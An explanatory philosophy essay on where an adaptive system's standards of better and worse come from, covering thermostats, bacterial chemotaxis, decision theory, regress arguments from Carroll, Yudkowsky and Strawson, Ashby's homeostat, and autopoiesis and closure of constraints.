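# Where an Adaptive System's Standards of Better and Worse Come From

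## What it means for a system to have a standard of better and worse

An adaptive system changes its behaviour or structure in response to its circumstances. In some adaptive systems, certain changes count as improvements and others as setbacks, and philosophers and theoretical biologists disagree about where that distinction comes from. A river, a thermostat and a bacterium swimming towards sugar illustrate what needs explaining.

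If a landslide blocks a river, the water pools behind the rubble. It may spill over at the lowest point and reach low ground by a new route, or it may stay in the valley and form a lake. We wouldn't call the lake a mistake, because the river has no standard by which reaching low ground is better.

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting on its dial. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. If its contacts stick and the room falls to 12 degrees while the dial is set to 20, the thermostat has failed.

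The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is too short to measure a difference in sugar concentration between its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier as it swims. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards higher concentrations. A cell with a defect in this mechanism wanders instead, and biologists readily describe it as failing to climb the gradient. By contrast, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that it makes little sense to describe a planet as failing to follow its orbit.

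### Regularities and norms

Systems that have a standard of better and worse differ from those that don't in what people conclude when events depart from expectation. If a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers look for an error in the prediction or for another body nearby, but if a thermostat leaves the room cold, the householder looks for a fault in the thermostat. A thermostat with sticking contacts still obeys the laws of physics as strictly as falling rubble does, so obeying those laws cannot be what separates the two kinds of system.

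Philosophers mark this difference by separating a regularity, which is what usually happens, from a norm, which is a standard that events can violate. A river that floods every April for fifty years and stays within its banks in the fifty-first has broken a regularity but violated no norm. A usual outcome can also violate a norm. When the sugar runs out in a dish of cells, nearly every cell starves, yet it still seems right to say that things are going badly for them. According to Barandiaran and Egbert, the French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem built on this point, denying that an account of disease should begin with an organism's distance from the population average.

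Ordinary speech is looser than this. Farmers say that the rains have failed, and an engineer might say the same of a river that no longer fills a reservoir. Both are measuring the water against their own needs, and neither would look for the standard in the rain or the river. To some extent, the householder does the same with the thermostat. But the thermostat is the most useful of the three cases because its designer built a human need into it as a dial and a switch, so something inside it corresponds to the standard, even if the need is somebody else's.

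A *standard* is whatever ranks a system's states or changes as better or worse. A *preference* is narrower: it is a ranking of outcomes that guides what the system does. A mechanic ranks deep tread on a tyre above shallow tread, so there is a standard for tyres, but the tyre has no preference because the ranking doesn't affect how it rolls. A thermostat's ranking does control its switch. Whether that is enough for a preference depends on how the word is defined. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains an agent's choices, and in that sense neither a thermostat nor, presumably, a bacterium has any. The wider sense leaves the matter open, which is useful when the dispute is over how preferences arise.

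### Origin, content and authority

Someone who asks where a system's standard comes from may be asking about the standard's *origin* (what caused it to exist), its *content* (what it ranks above what), or its *authority* (whether it gives the system any reason to comply).

Neither the origin of a standard nor its content can be inferred from the other. Suppose a resident sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. The standard comes from the engineer who designed the comparison between the dial setting and the room temperature, and from the resident who turned the dial. Its content is a ranking by closeness to 20, with 19 above 15 and 15 above 12. When the resident turns the dial down to 5 for a holiday, the standard still comes from the same two people, but it now ranks 12 above 15. If a cat then brushes against the dial and leaves it at 20, the thermostat behaves just as it did when the resident chose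 20, although nobody chose the setting this time.

A standard's authority is a separate question from its origin and content. Someone who knew the thermostat's whole history and its exact ranking of temperatures would still not know whether it had any reason to keep the room at 20 degrees. Most people would say it has none. The resident may have a reason, such as a sick child sleeping in the room, and that reason doesn't depend on who set the dial.

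The three questions are harder to keep apart in the bacterium, because food can seem to answer them all. Evolution made the cell climb towards food, so food seems to be what the standard favours and what the cell has reason to want. Experiments on *E. coli* cast doubt on the claim that the standard favours food. The cells also swim towards some compounds that they do not take up, and certain amino acids of little nutritional value attract them more strongly than any sugar. A cell that climbs one of those gradients is succeeding if its standard ranks high concentrations above low ones, but this is much less clear if the standard ranks feeding above starving. An account of the swimming mechanism alone will not establish which of these standards the cell has.

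### Four meanings of "from outside"

People who ask whether a system's standard is its own usually want to know whether it came from outside the system, and "outside" can mean at least four things.

A designer or a user may supply the standard. Barandiaran and Egbert argue that what counts as good functioning in a robot, a car or a coffee machine depends on the design specification, the social setting or the user's intentions, and hardly at all on how the machine itself runs. They add that the same object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. A coffee machine that only heats water is broken as a coffee machine but works as a kettle, and inspecting its parts won't show which standard applies.

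A system may instead inherit its standard from its ancestors. *E. coli* inherited its habit of suppressing tumbles from cells that already had it, and biologists explain the habit's spread by the advantage it gave them. Philosophers have often noticed the resemblance between this source and a designer. Both are outside the system, but in the case of ancestry nobody intended the result.

A system's standard of better and worse can also come from its present surroundings. A gull that has learned to follow the plough ranks freshly turned fields above others because it has recently found worms there. It inherited the ability to learn but not this ranking, and a gull on another coast will have learned a different one.

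Finally, the standard may exist only in an observer's description. Someone watching a stream can describe it as seeking the sea, which makes a dam count as a setback, but the water would flow the same way without that description.

A position can reject some of these and accept others. Those who ground norms in a living system's present organisation want the norms to be independent of evolutionary history and of anyone's design or use. They can still accept that surroundings matter, since which movements keep a cell alive depends on where the sugar is. Those who ground norms in natural selection reject dependence on a designer but accept dependence on evolutionary history. So whether a system can have preferences that nothing outside gave it depends on which "outside" is meant, and much of the apparent disagreement is about that.

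### Preferences as a starting point in decision theory

Decision theory, the best-developed branch of the theory of rational agents, does not settle what it means for a system to have a standard of better and worse. Decision theorists study how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain, and they begin from a preference ordering that the agent already has. The two basic conditions on this ordering are completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

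John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 work on the theory of games, showed how to attach numbers to such an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has an example with three holidays. A traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. To find out how far apart they stand, one offers her a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjusts the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose that this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If one sets the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then

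u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and satisfy a few other axioms, then numbers of this kind exist, and the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility (the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability). The zero and unit are arbitrary, so if u represents the ordering, a·u + b does too for any positive a. Utility in this sense is a record of what the agent prefers and by what relative margins, and doesn't explain why she prefers it.

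The axioms restrict what an agent can prefer very little. Suppose a second traveller likes Amsterdam best and Cardiff least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and the same lottery. Her utilities are 1 for Amsterdam, 1/4 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff, and she satisfies every axiom that the first traveller satisfies. Any ordering that satisfies the axioms can be reversed in this way and still satisfy them, so an agent that ranks starving above eating can satisfy them too.

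The best-known argument that preferences should be transitive also takes the agent's standard as given. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Starting with A, she will trade it for B and B for C, then pay a little to get A back, which leaves her where she began but poorer. This is a problem for her only because she would rather have kept the money, and the argument does not explain where that preference came from.

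The statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) uses the running example of a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. She can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage lists the consequence of each act for each state of the egg, from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. The cook has to rank these consequences herself, because the list doesn't, and a cook with the opposite preferences could use the same list. Savage lets many things count as consequences, including money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God, and he allows the person deciding to be a family, a corporation or a nation. He remarks in passing that there is no disputing about taste.

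Decision theorists deliberately set aside questions about which desires are appropriate so that they can study how attitudes fit together. This omission does little harm when the subject is an adult human, because we can ask her what she likes. It matters more for a bacterium, or for an artificial system whose makers have to decide what it should pursue. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the common practice of treating human preferences as the basic target of AI alignment. It argues that expected utility theory leaves open which preferences are acceptable, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If it is right about people, preferences are not basic, and we can ask the same question about the values.

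### Simon on reason and Hume on "ought"

Herbert Simon, the American political scientist and economist, thought that reasoning alone could never establish a standard of better and worse. Smus, in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, quotes a passage from Simon's book that calls reason "wholly instrumental", meaning that it can help people find the means to their ends but is little help in choosing the ends. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, traces the idea to a paper Simon wrote as an undergraduate on how Milwaukee's city government divided scarce funds among competing aims. Simon came to see that the officials' choice of values determined what the facts meant for their decision. He later argued that reasoning requires premises, and that these must include "should's" as well as "is's". Justifying those premises by logic requires further premises, which are just as much postulated.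 This regress of justification does not by itself show that an earlier "should" must have *caused* each later one, which is a claim about origin and needs a separate argument.

David Hume had seen a related gap in the eighteenth century. No collection of statements about how things are entails a statement about how they ought to be. From a full description of a bacterium's chemistry, one can work out that the cell will tumble less when sugar is rising, but not that it ought to. In the terms used above, one can describe a standard's origin and content entirely in "is" statements, but not its authority. According to Barandiaran and Egbert, Immanuel Kant responded by looking for norms in the conditions that make a thing possible at all. They illustrate this with the rule against lying, since nobody could communicate in language if everybody lied all the time.

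### Five positions

Five positions on the source of standards have shaped the debate. The first is that every standard descends from some earlier structure, so no system starts from nothing. The second is that a system which must keep working to exist thereby creates a standard for itself, since some changes help keep it going and others help destroy it. Defenders of natural selection reply that the standard for a trait is whatever it did in the past that explains why selection kept it. The fourth position, which is chiefly about authority, is that being an agent commits one to certain aims, much as playing chess commits one to trying for checkmate. The fifth and most deflationary is that having a preference is behaving in a way that an observer can usefully describe as preferring, with no further fact beyond the behaviour and the best description of it.

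## The argument that every standard comes from an earlier structure

A system can't pick the better of two standards without some way of telling which is better. The case for thinking that every standard descends from an earlier structure rests on this observation. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that treats a change as an improvement has a standard that ranks the state after the change above the state before it.
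2. If a system adopted a standard because it was better than the alternatives, the system compared them by a standard that it already had.
3. A system with a finite past has adopted standards only a finite number of times.
4. Therefore the system began with a standard that it did not adopt for being better.

Suppose a woman used to judge her working days by what she earned and now judges them by whether she got home in time for dinner. She changed because she decided that money mattered only if it made her family happy, so she judged both standards by a third. She may have chosen that one too. But as a newborn she preferred sweet tastes to bitter ones without having weighed the alternatives.

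### Carroll's tortoise and Yudkowsky's rock

Lewis Carroll, the author of the Alice books, was also a mathematician, and in 1895 he published a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". It concerns a step of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

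The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then proposes D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and the list grows without end. The tortoise lacks the habit of drawing the conclusion from premises he accepts, and no extra premise will give it to him, because following a rule of inference is something a reasoner does with premises.

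Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, extended Carroll's dialogue from belief to action in *Created Already in Motion* (2008). He imagines a mind which believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", and that there is a toddler on the tracks. The mind will do nothing unless it also has a mechanism that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to its muscles. Yudkowsky calls this mechanism a dynamic, meaning a process that happens in the mind rather than data stored there. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to act on fuzzle beliefs would not make the mind act. Neither would a proof that minds with the dynamic are more fuzzle, unless the mind already tended to replace its own code with code it believed to be more fuzzle. A rock has no dynamics of this kind, so nobody can argue it into having a standard.

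One reader of *Created Already In Motion* objected that the regress returns, because the mind would need a second dynamic to tell it to run the first, then a third, and so on. The reply was that a dynamic acts rather than giving instructions. This seems right, since a mousetrap snaps shut when a mouse treads on it and needs no second mechanism to make it respond to the spring. Another reader suggested that in humans the dynamic comes first, because people already act on some things before they have any idea of fuzzleness, and then attach the word to the kind of thing they act on.

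Yudkowsky's companion post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), is about persuasion. Suppose a mind accepts an argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts at a certain moment. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with an extra part that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. Both minds obey the laws of physics, but only one finds the argument convincing. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is a property of minds and not of arguments.

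Yudkowsky says the same of learning from evidence. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and wants the probability that the next will be red. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of red balls and two to the number of draws, which gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. A mind that started with different beliefs about the barrel could follow Bayes's rule just as faithfully and arrive at 2/7. He argues that removing every prior assumption from a mind would not make it an impartial judge between these answers, because it could then reason no better than a rock.

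The transistor example shows more about physical systems than about minds. A device with enough of these extra parts would stop counting as a mind, so philosophers who hold that every agent must share certain aims can say that the exceptions aren't agents. This objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that a standard affects behaviour only if some mechanism already implements it. The word "created" in Yudkowsky's title also suggests a creator, but his argument requires only that the mechanism exists, and it could have arisen by accident.

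### Strawson's regress of principles of choice

The British philosopher Galen Strawson uses the same kind of regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. In "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), he starts from the claim that when people act for reasons, they do what they do because of the way they are mentally. To be ultimately responsible for the action, then, a person must be ultimately responsible for being that way, which means she must have chosen to be that way, consciously and for reasons. But she can choose for reasons only if she already has principles of choice (P1), such as preferences, values or ideals. To be responsible for choosing by P1, she must have chosen P1, which requires earlier principles (P2), and so on in a series she could never finish.

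Strawson doesn't think chance would make a person responsible for her values. If an undetermined event in her brain gave her new values, she would be lucky or unlucky to have them, but no more responsible for them than for her old ones.

He concludes only that the woman in his argument lacks ultimate responsibility for her preferences. She still has preferences at every stage, and they guide her actions. Many philosophers reject even this conclusion, because they think a person can be responsible for acting on values she never chose, as long as she understands them and would stand by them on reflection. Either way, the regress gives no reason to deny that her preferences are real or to think that somebody else must have designed them.

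### Ashby on machines that change their own organisation

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), asked a similar question about systems that don't think about standards at all. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) challenged the common view that no machine can be both determinate and able to change its own internal organisation spontaneously. He thought there was good evidence that the nervous system is both.

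His solution depends on what he called step-functions, variables that hold one value for a while and then jump to another. Suppose a machine multiplies a number x by a factor a at every step. The factor starts at 2, and switches permanently to 1/2 when x reaches 8. If x starts at 1, it runs

1, 2, 4, 8, 4, 2, 1.

Someone who can see x but not a will see the machine switch from doubling to halving for no visible reason, so that 4 leads to 8 the first time and to 2 the second. Someone who can see both variables will find one rule that never changes. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used this point to reconcile the view that organisms are determinate with the view that they change spontaneously. Both are right, because an organism can be determinate in its complete set of variables and still change spontaneously in the ones people can observe.

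Fifteen years after the first paper, Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) appeared to take the opposite view. Ashby accepted the word "self-organizing" for separate parts that join up. But Berrisford's *More on self-organisation varieties* (2017) quotes him as saying that no machine can be self-organizing in the sense of changing from a bad way of behaving to a good one.

The argument turns on a definition, and Cosma Shalizi summarises it in his notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. A system's organisation is the rule that takes each present state to the next. Write S for the set of states and f for the rule, so that f maps S to S, and suppose that the machine stops following f and starts following another rule, g. There are three ways to account for the change:

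- The change depends on the machine's state. Then the machine was following a single rule all along, namely "apply f in these states and g in those", and its organisation hasn't changed.
- The change depends on an input from outside S. Then the organisation has changed, but the machine didn't change it.
- The change depends on an input, and we decide to count the source of the input as part of the machine. Then we have a larger set of states, and one fixed rule covers all of them.

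In the doubling machine, the larger states are pairs of values for x and a. The same rule applies at every step, taking (4, 2) to (8, 2), then to (4, 1/2), and then to (2, 1/2).

Ashby's two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Organisation can change if the machine is defined as the visible variables, but not if it also includes everything that affects them. Shalizi adds that most people who talk about self-organisation probably don't have Ashby's definition in mind. "Outside" here means only outside the set of variables being reorganised, so the factor a may sit in the same metal box as x. Ashby's argument shows that something other than those variables must do the reorganising, but not that it is a designer or an environment, or that it has a standard.

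Berrisford goes further and holds that if one process changes another from bad to good, the first process must have a sense of better and worse. We can test this claim on a machine that Ashby had already built.

### The homeostat

Ashby wanted to explain why learning usually changes behaviour for the better. His standard example was a kitten meeting a fire. At first it may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, dab at them with a paw or stalk them. Later it settles at a distance where it is neither too hot nor too cold.

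Ashby needed a definition of "better" that made no mention of the kitten's thoughts, and he based it on survival. An animal has certain *essential variables* that must stay within limits for it to live. If a man's hair goes from four inches to one, the change is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. On this definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside its limits. According to Ashby, the species determines which variables are essential and what their limits are.

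The homeostat was a machine that kept its own variables within limits. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and the currents it received pushed its own magnet one way or the other. The strength and direction of these connections determined whether the magnets returned to the centre after a push or swung further and further away.

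Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, each giving a different setting for the connections. The four switches together allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took these settings from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch began to step through its positions. It stopped when the magnet came back within the limit.

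In one trial Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet moved past the limit, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In another trial with three units, he joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so they had to move together, a complication he thought of only after building the machine. The units became unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a combination that held the magnets steady. When he removed the fibre, the same combination became unstable.

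The trial with the fibre illustrates another claim from the 1962 paper, that no organisation is good in itself. An organisation may be good in one context, or by one criterion, and bad in another. Similarly, an automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level if the engineer has connected it to the ailerons correctly, but the same circuit makes every roll worse if he has connected it in reverse.

The homeostat's standard came from Ashby, who chose the relay and with it the 45-degree limit that determined which settings the machine kept. Nobody chose the settings themselves, which came from the random numbers and the machine's surroundings, and in the case of the fibre nobody had foreseen the problem that they solved. But if Ashby had wired the relay to close when the magnets were near the centre, the machine would have discarded the stable settings and kept the ones that drove the magnets away. *The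 ECCO System*, a dissertation, describes the homeostat as having "no teleological element and no fixed error-control mechanism". The claim about error control is fair, since the connections that corrected errors did change, but the claim that there was no teleological element is harder to accept, because the relay gave the machine a fixed end.

Berrisford's claim is stronger here, but only if "a sense of better and worse" can mean a relay that closes at a certain current. The stepping switch did not compare settings or record the ones it had tried. It kept moving while the relay was closed. If that is enough for a standard, a standard can be a very simple mechanism, and it becomes easier to believe that something without a standard could have assembled one.

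### Selection without a standard

Ashby also thought that selection needs no special machinery. In a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he argues that every machine selects as it goes to equilibrium. Most of a system's states are not equilibria, so settling into one reduces the number of states the system can be in. He calls this selection in a "purely objective sense", in that the system rejects some states by leaving them and retains others by staying in them.

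The claim about equilibrium is too general. As Shalizi points out, some chaotic systems wander over nearly all of their possible states and never settle. If a four-state machine goes from state 1 to 2, from 2 and 4 to 3, and from 3 to itself, it will end in state 3 wherever it starts. If it instead goes from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1, it will cycle through all four states forever and select none of them. Ashby's kind of selection requires a rule that takes different states to the same state. Many systems have such a rule, especially those that lose energy to friction.

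Where this selection does occur, it is a regularity and doesn't amount to a standard. A ball that rolls into a trough and a blocked river that forms a lake have both "selected" an equilibrium, but neither would have failed by ending up somewhere else.

This makes the homeostat harder to classify. Ashby observes that if we count the switch positions among its variables, the homeostat has one permanent pattern of behaviour, like any other stable machine, and it settles into a stable state just as the ball settles into its trough. We can say that a setting failed only if we separate the magnets from the switches and treat the 45-degree limit as one that matters. The limit mattered to Ashby, but it is less clear that it mattered for the homeostat, which would have come to no harm if its magnets had stayed at 60 degrees. An animal whose blood pressure stays at 30 dies, and many theorists consider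 this the crucial difference.

### Weak and strong inheritance

People can take two different claims from the regress argument. The *weak inheritance claim* is that every standard came from some earlier structure, which need not have been a standard. The *strong inheritance claim* is that every standard has an earlier standard that produced or justifies it.

The premises support the weak claim. They show that a system starts with a standard it didn't choose. If we add that nothing comes from nothing, something earlier must have produced that standard.

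They do not support the strong claim, and they count against it if it is about what produced a standard. If each of a system's standards came from an earlier standard of its own, there would be no first one, and the system would need an infinite past. The first standard could have come from a different system, as the homeostat's came from Ashby, but Ashby's ancestry runs back through animals and cells to chemistry on the early Earth that, on almost anyone's view, had no standards. So at some point a standard must have come from something that had none. If instead a creator with standards made the universe, the creator's standards would have no earlier source, and the strong claim would still be false.

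The weak claim, that every standard comes from some earlier structure, is very likely true, but it applies equally to things like mountains. It rules out only standards that appear from nowhere, which few people have defended. People disagree about whether the earlier structure was a designer, an ancestor, an environment or an earlier stage of the system itself, and the weak claim leaves that open.

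### Ways to stop the regress

When someone keeps asking what lies behind a standard, the chain of answers can go on forever, turn back on itself, or stop at something unchosen. How good each option is depends on whether the person is asking what caused the standard or what justifies it.

An infinite chain cannot explain what causes a standard, because no organism or machine has been choosing standards forever. It is at least consistent as an account of what justifies a standard, since there may be a further reason behind every reason. But nobody could go through them all, and an endless series of reasons for one standard doesn't rule out an endless series for its opposite.

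Circular dependence can explain how standards last, but not how they first arose, because a standard would have to exist already to help produce itself. The two halves of a stone arch hold each other up, but the builder needed scaffolding until both were in place. Those who ground standards in self-maintenance rely on this kind of circle. Circular justification is easier to achieve and less useful. If a man does whatever his horoscope recommends, and it recommends trusting horoscopes, that gives him no reason to adopt the standard. Meeting its own criteria is not enough to make a standard good, though this doesn't mean a system can never improve its standards from within.

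The remaining option, which is Yudkowsky's answer, is that a system starts with a standard it didn't choose. Of the three options, only this one explains how a system could come to have its first standard. But it doesn't fully justify that standard. As a reader of *Created Already In Motion* pointed out, having to start somewhere doesn't show that you are starting in the right place. For example, a newborn's preference for sweet tastes gets her to feed before she can reason about food, but the preference lasts into adulthood, when it can lead her to eat sugar that harms her teeth.

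## The case that self-maintenance creates a standard

Unlike the homeostat, an animal has to keep working to exist. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think this difference is enough to create a standard of better and worse, whether or not anybody designed the system or is watching it.

### From Kant to Varela

The idea goes back to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which compares organisms with artefacts. The wheels of a watch serve the whole only because a watchmaker had the whole in mind. The parts of a tree also serve the whole, but no craftsman made them. The tree grows its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, an "organised and self-organising being". *With Kant, Beyond Kant* separates two requirements in this description. The parts must depend on the whole for their existence and form, and they must produce one another without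 following anyone's plan.

Kant doubted that science could show that organisms really have purposes. He thought biologists had to study them as if somebody had designed them, and that it was absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, he was still thinking in terms of a designer, since he could only conceive of a whole shaping its parts if an idea of the whole came first. Modern theorists keep Kant's view that an organism's parts produce one another, but drop the requirement that an idea of the whole come first.

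Canguilhem denied that disease is distance from the population average. In *The Normal and the Pathological*, first published in 1943, he also held that to live is to set norms, because no organism is indifferent to its conditions. In his view, a healthy person can adopt new norms when circumstances change, while a sick person can manage only within a narrow range of circumstances. He drew on the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, whose brain-injured patients coped by keeping to a rigidly ordered routine.

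The philosopher Hans Jonas based his account on metabolism. A stone persists without doing anything, but an organism must constantly replace its matter to keep existing. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." He also thought that freedom and need grow together. An animal can move to food that a plant cannot reach, but it needs more food to do so.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea a more exact form. They coined the word *autopoiesis* (self-production) for a network of processes that makes the components that carry out those processes, including a boundary around them. Their simplest example was the cell. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recalls that they first described living things as purposeless machines, with purposes existing only in an observer's description. Varela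 later changed his mind. In a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, published after Varela's death, he returned to Kant and argued that life has "intrinsic teleology", meaning purposes of its own.

Theorists had therefore used the same theory of how cells are organised both to deny purposes and to affirm them. Weber and Varela added Jonas's point that an organism can cease to exist at any time. Theorists now call this condition *precariousness*, meaning that the system will break down unless it keeps acting to prevent it.

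### The argument in steps

The position's holders differ in their vocabulary, but most of them accept an argument of this form:

1. Some systems are far from thermodynamic equilibrium.
2. These systems decay unless they keep acting.
3. Their parts produce and maintain the conditions for one another, so the system's activity helps to keep it in existence.
4. Some events therefore help the system to continue and others do not, whoever is watching.
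5. The system's own organisation therefore sets a standard by which events are better or worse for it.

A system is at thermodynamic equilibrium when it has no tendency to change, like a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, contrasts a rock with a hurricane. Chemical bonds hold the rock's atoms in place, so it needs no supply of energy to stay as it is, whereas the hurricane lasts only while energy and matter flow through it. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, argues that philosophers find it hard to explain how norms could arise because they think of the world as made of substances, like the rock. He prefers to start from processes, because the fact that some of them last needs explaining.

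For the third step, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use a candle flame as a simple case. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises the wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and removes the burnt gases. Combustion, in turn, keeps the flame going, so the wax is still burning partly because of what the burning does. A system can maintain itself while depending on its surroundings, as the flame depends on wax and air that it didn't make.

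The fourth step needs a system whose boundary doesn't depend on an observer. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give the example of a desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer, which make up a "workplace" only because somebody uses them together. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, each observer would need another, and so on without end. They conclude that some systems must mark themselves off. At most this shows that some boundaries don't depend on an observer. To show that a cell's boundary is one of them, they need the further criterion that a cell's processes depend on one another in a way that a desk and a lamp do not.

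In the fifth step, Mossio and colleagues say that the system "must" behave in a certain way or it would cease to exist, and that its activity becomes its own norm in this way. This step is the most disputed because Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" seems to separate what keeps a system going from what it ought to do.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, describe more exactly what it takes for parts to maintain one another. They distinguish a *process*, which is a change in matter or energy such as a chemical reaction, from a *constraint*, which affects how a process goes but stays the same, in the relevant respect, throughout.

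Enzymes are the standard example. The enzyme lactase splits the sugar in milk into two smaller sugars. Each split takes a fraction of a second and leaves the enzyme unchanged. Over a longer period, the enzyme breaks down and the body has to make more. Lactase is therefore a constraint during the reaction, but it is also the product of a process that runs over a longer time scale.

One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or repairs the first. For example, a cell builds its enzymes on ribosomes, structures that hold the ingredients in place as they join, and it needs enzymes to build ribosomes. A set of constraints has *closure* when each depends on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. Closure applies only to the constraints, since matter and energy still pass in and out of the cell.

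*Life as Plasmas* (2026) connects this idea with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's work-constraint cycle. Hot gas can push a piston only if a cylinder constrains it, and making the cylinder took work. A factory did that work for a car's engine, but a cell rebuilds its own constraints using the energy that flows through them.

Barandiaran's 2025 paper includes a simple protocell, a hypothetical forerunner of living cells, with three reactions:

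A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. Adding the reactions together gives A + F → 2A + M + W, so each round uses one molecule of food and leaves the cell with an extra A and a molecule of M. The M molecules form a membrane, which keeps the other ingredients together and controls how fast food enters and waste leaves. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane will fail. If the membrane lets food in too quickly, the cell will burst, and if it lets food in too slowly, the reactions will run down. M can form too slowly in the protocell because the membrane depends on it, whereas in an open beaker there would be no membrane at risk.

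According to *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026), the main theories of closure all describe a fixed point, which is something that an operation leaves unchanged. Let P(X) be the set of components that a set X produces when food is available, ignoring waste. For the protocell,

P({A, B, C, M}) = {A, B, C, M}.

But a dish with none of these molecules in it will not produce any, so the empty set is also a fixed point:

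P(∅) = ∅.

The equations describe a working protocell and an empty dish equally well, without ranking one above the other. To rank them, defenders of this view need precariousness as well as closure. The protocell is precarious because it can last only through its own activity, whereas the dish will stay empty without any.

### The water cycle and the candle flame

Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea. Each stage helps bring about the next. The philosopher Michael Ruse used this cycle as a counterexample to the idea that circular causation is enough to give parts functions. Mossio and colleagues replied that the water cycle may well maintain itself but doesn't produce distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

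The later definition of closure gives a stronger reply. Rain becomes the river instead of staying the same while channelling it, so the water cycle is a loop of processes, each turning into the next. Mountains constrain the cycle by forcing moist air upwards, but the cycle doesn't build the mountains. A river that carves the bed which channels it is a harder case. The bed is a constraint that depends on the process it constrains, but the river maintains no second constraint that helps to maintain the bed.

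Those who hold this position disagree about whether a flame has closure. Mossio and colleagues say it does, because its overall pattern and the burning molecules maintain each other. They also hold that closure creates norms, which implies that a draught can be bad for a flame. They deny only that the flame's parts have functions, since all the molecules contribute to a single pattern in the same way. *Life as Plasmas* uses closure to distinguish a cell from a flame.

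García-Valdecasas raises a similar problem about autocatalysis, in which chemicals speed up their own production. He argues that it meets the definition of autopoiesis but has no purposes. Mossio and colleagues would say that closure alone isn't enough for functions. Their example is a catalyst that only makes copies of itself. It has closure, but every copy makes the same contribution. If some copies began to produce a membrane that kept the raw materials concentrated, the system would have two kinds of part making different contributions, and each would have a function.

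This requirement makes sense for functions, because a part can't have a job of its own unless there is more than one job to do. It is less clear why the number of jobs should decide whether things can go well or badly for the whole system. Claiming that a cell has a standard and a flame doesn't requires another reason, perhaps that a cell can respond when its survival is threatened.

### Functions and malfunctions

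Mossio and colleagues say that a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait helps to maintain the system's organisation.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. It pumps the blood that keeps the body alive, the body builds and repairs it, and the body has other organs with different roles, such as lungs and kidneys. Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't produce it, so oxygen is useful to the body without having a function there.

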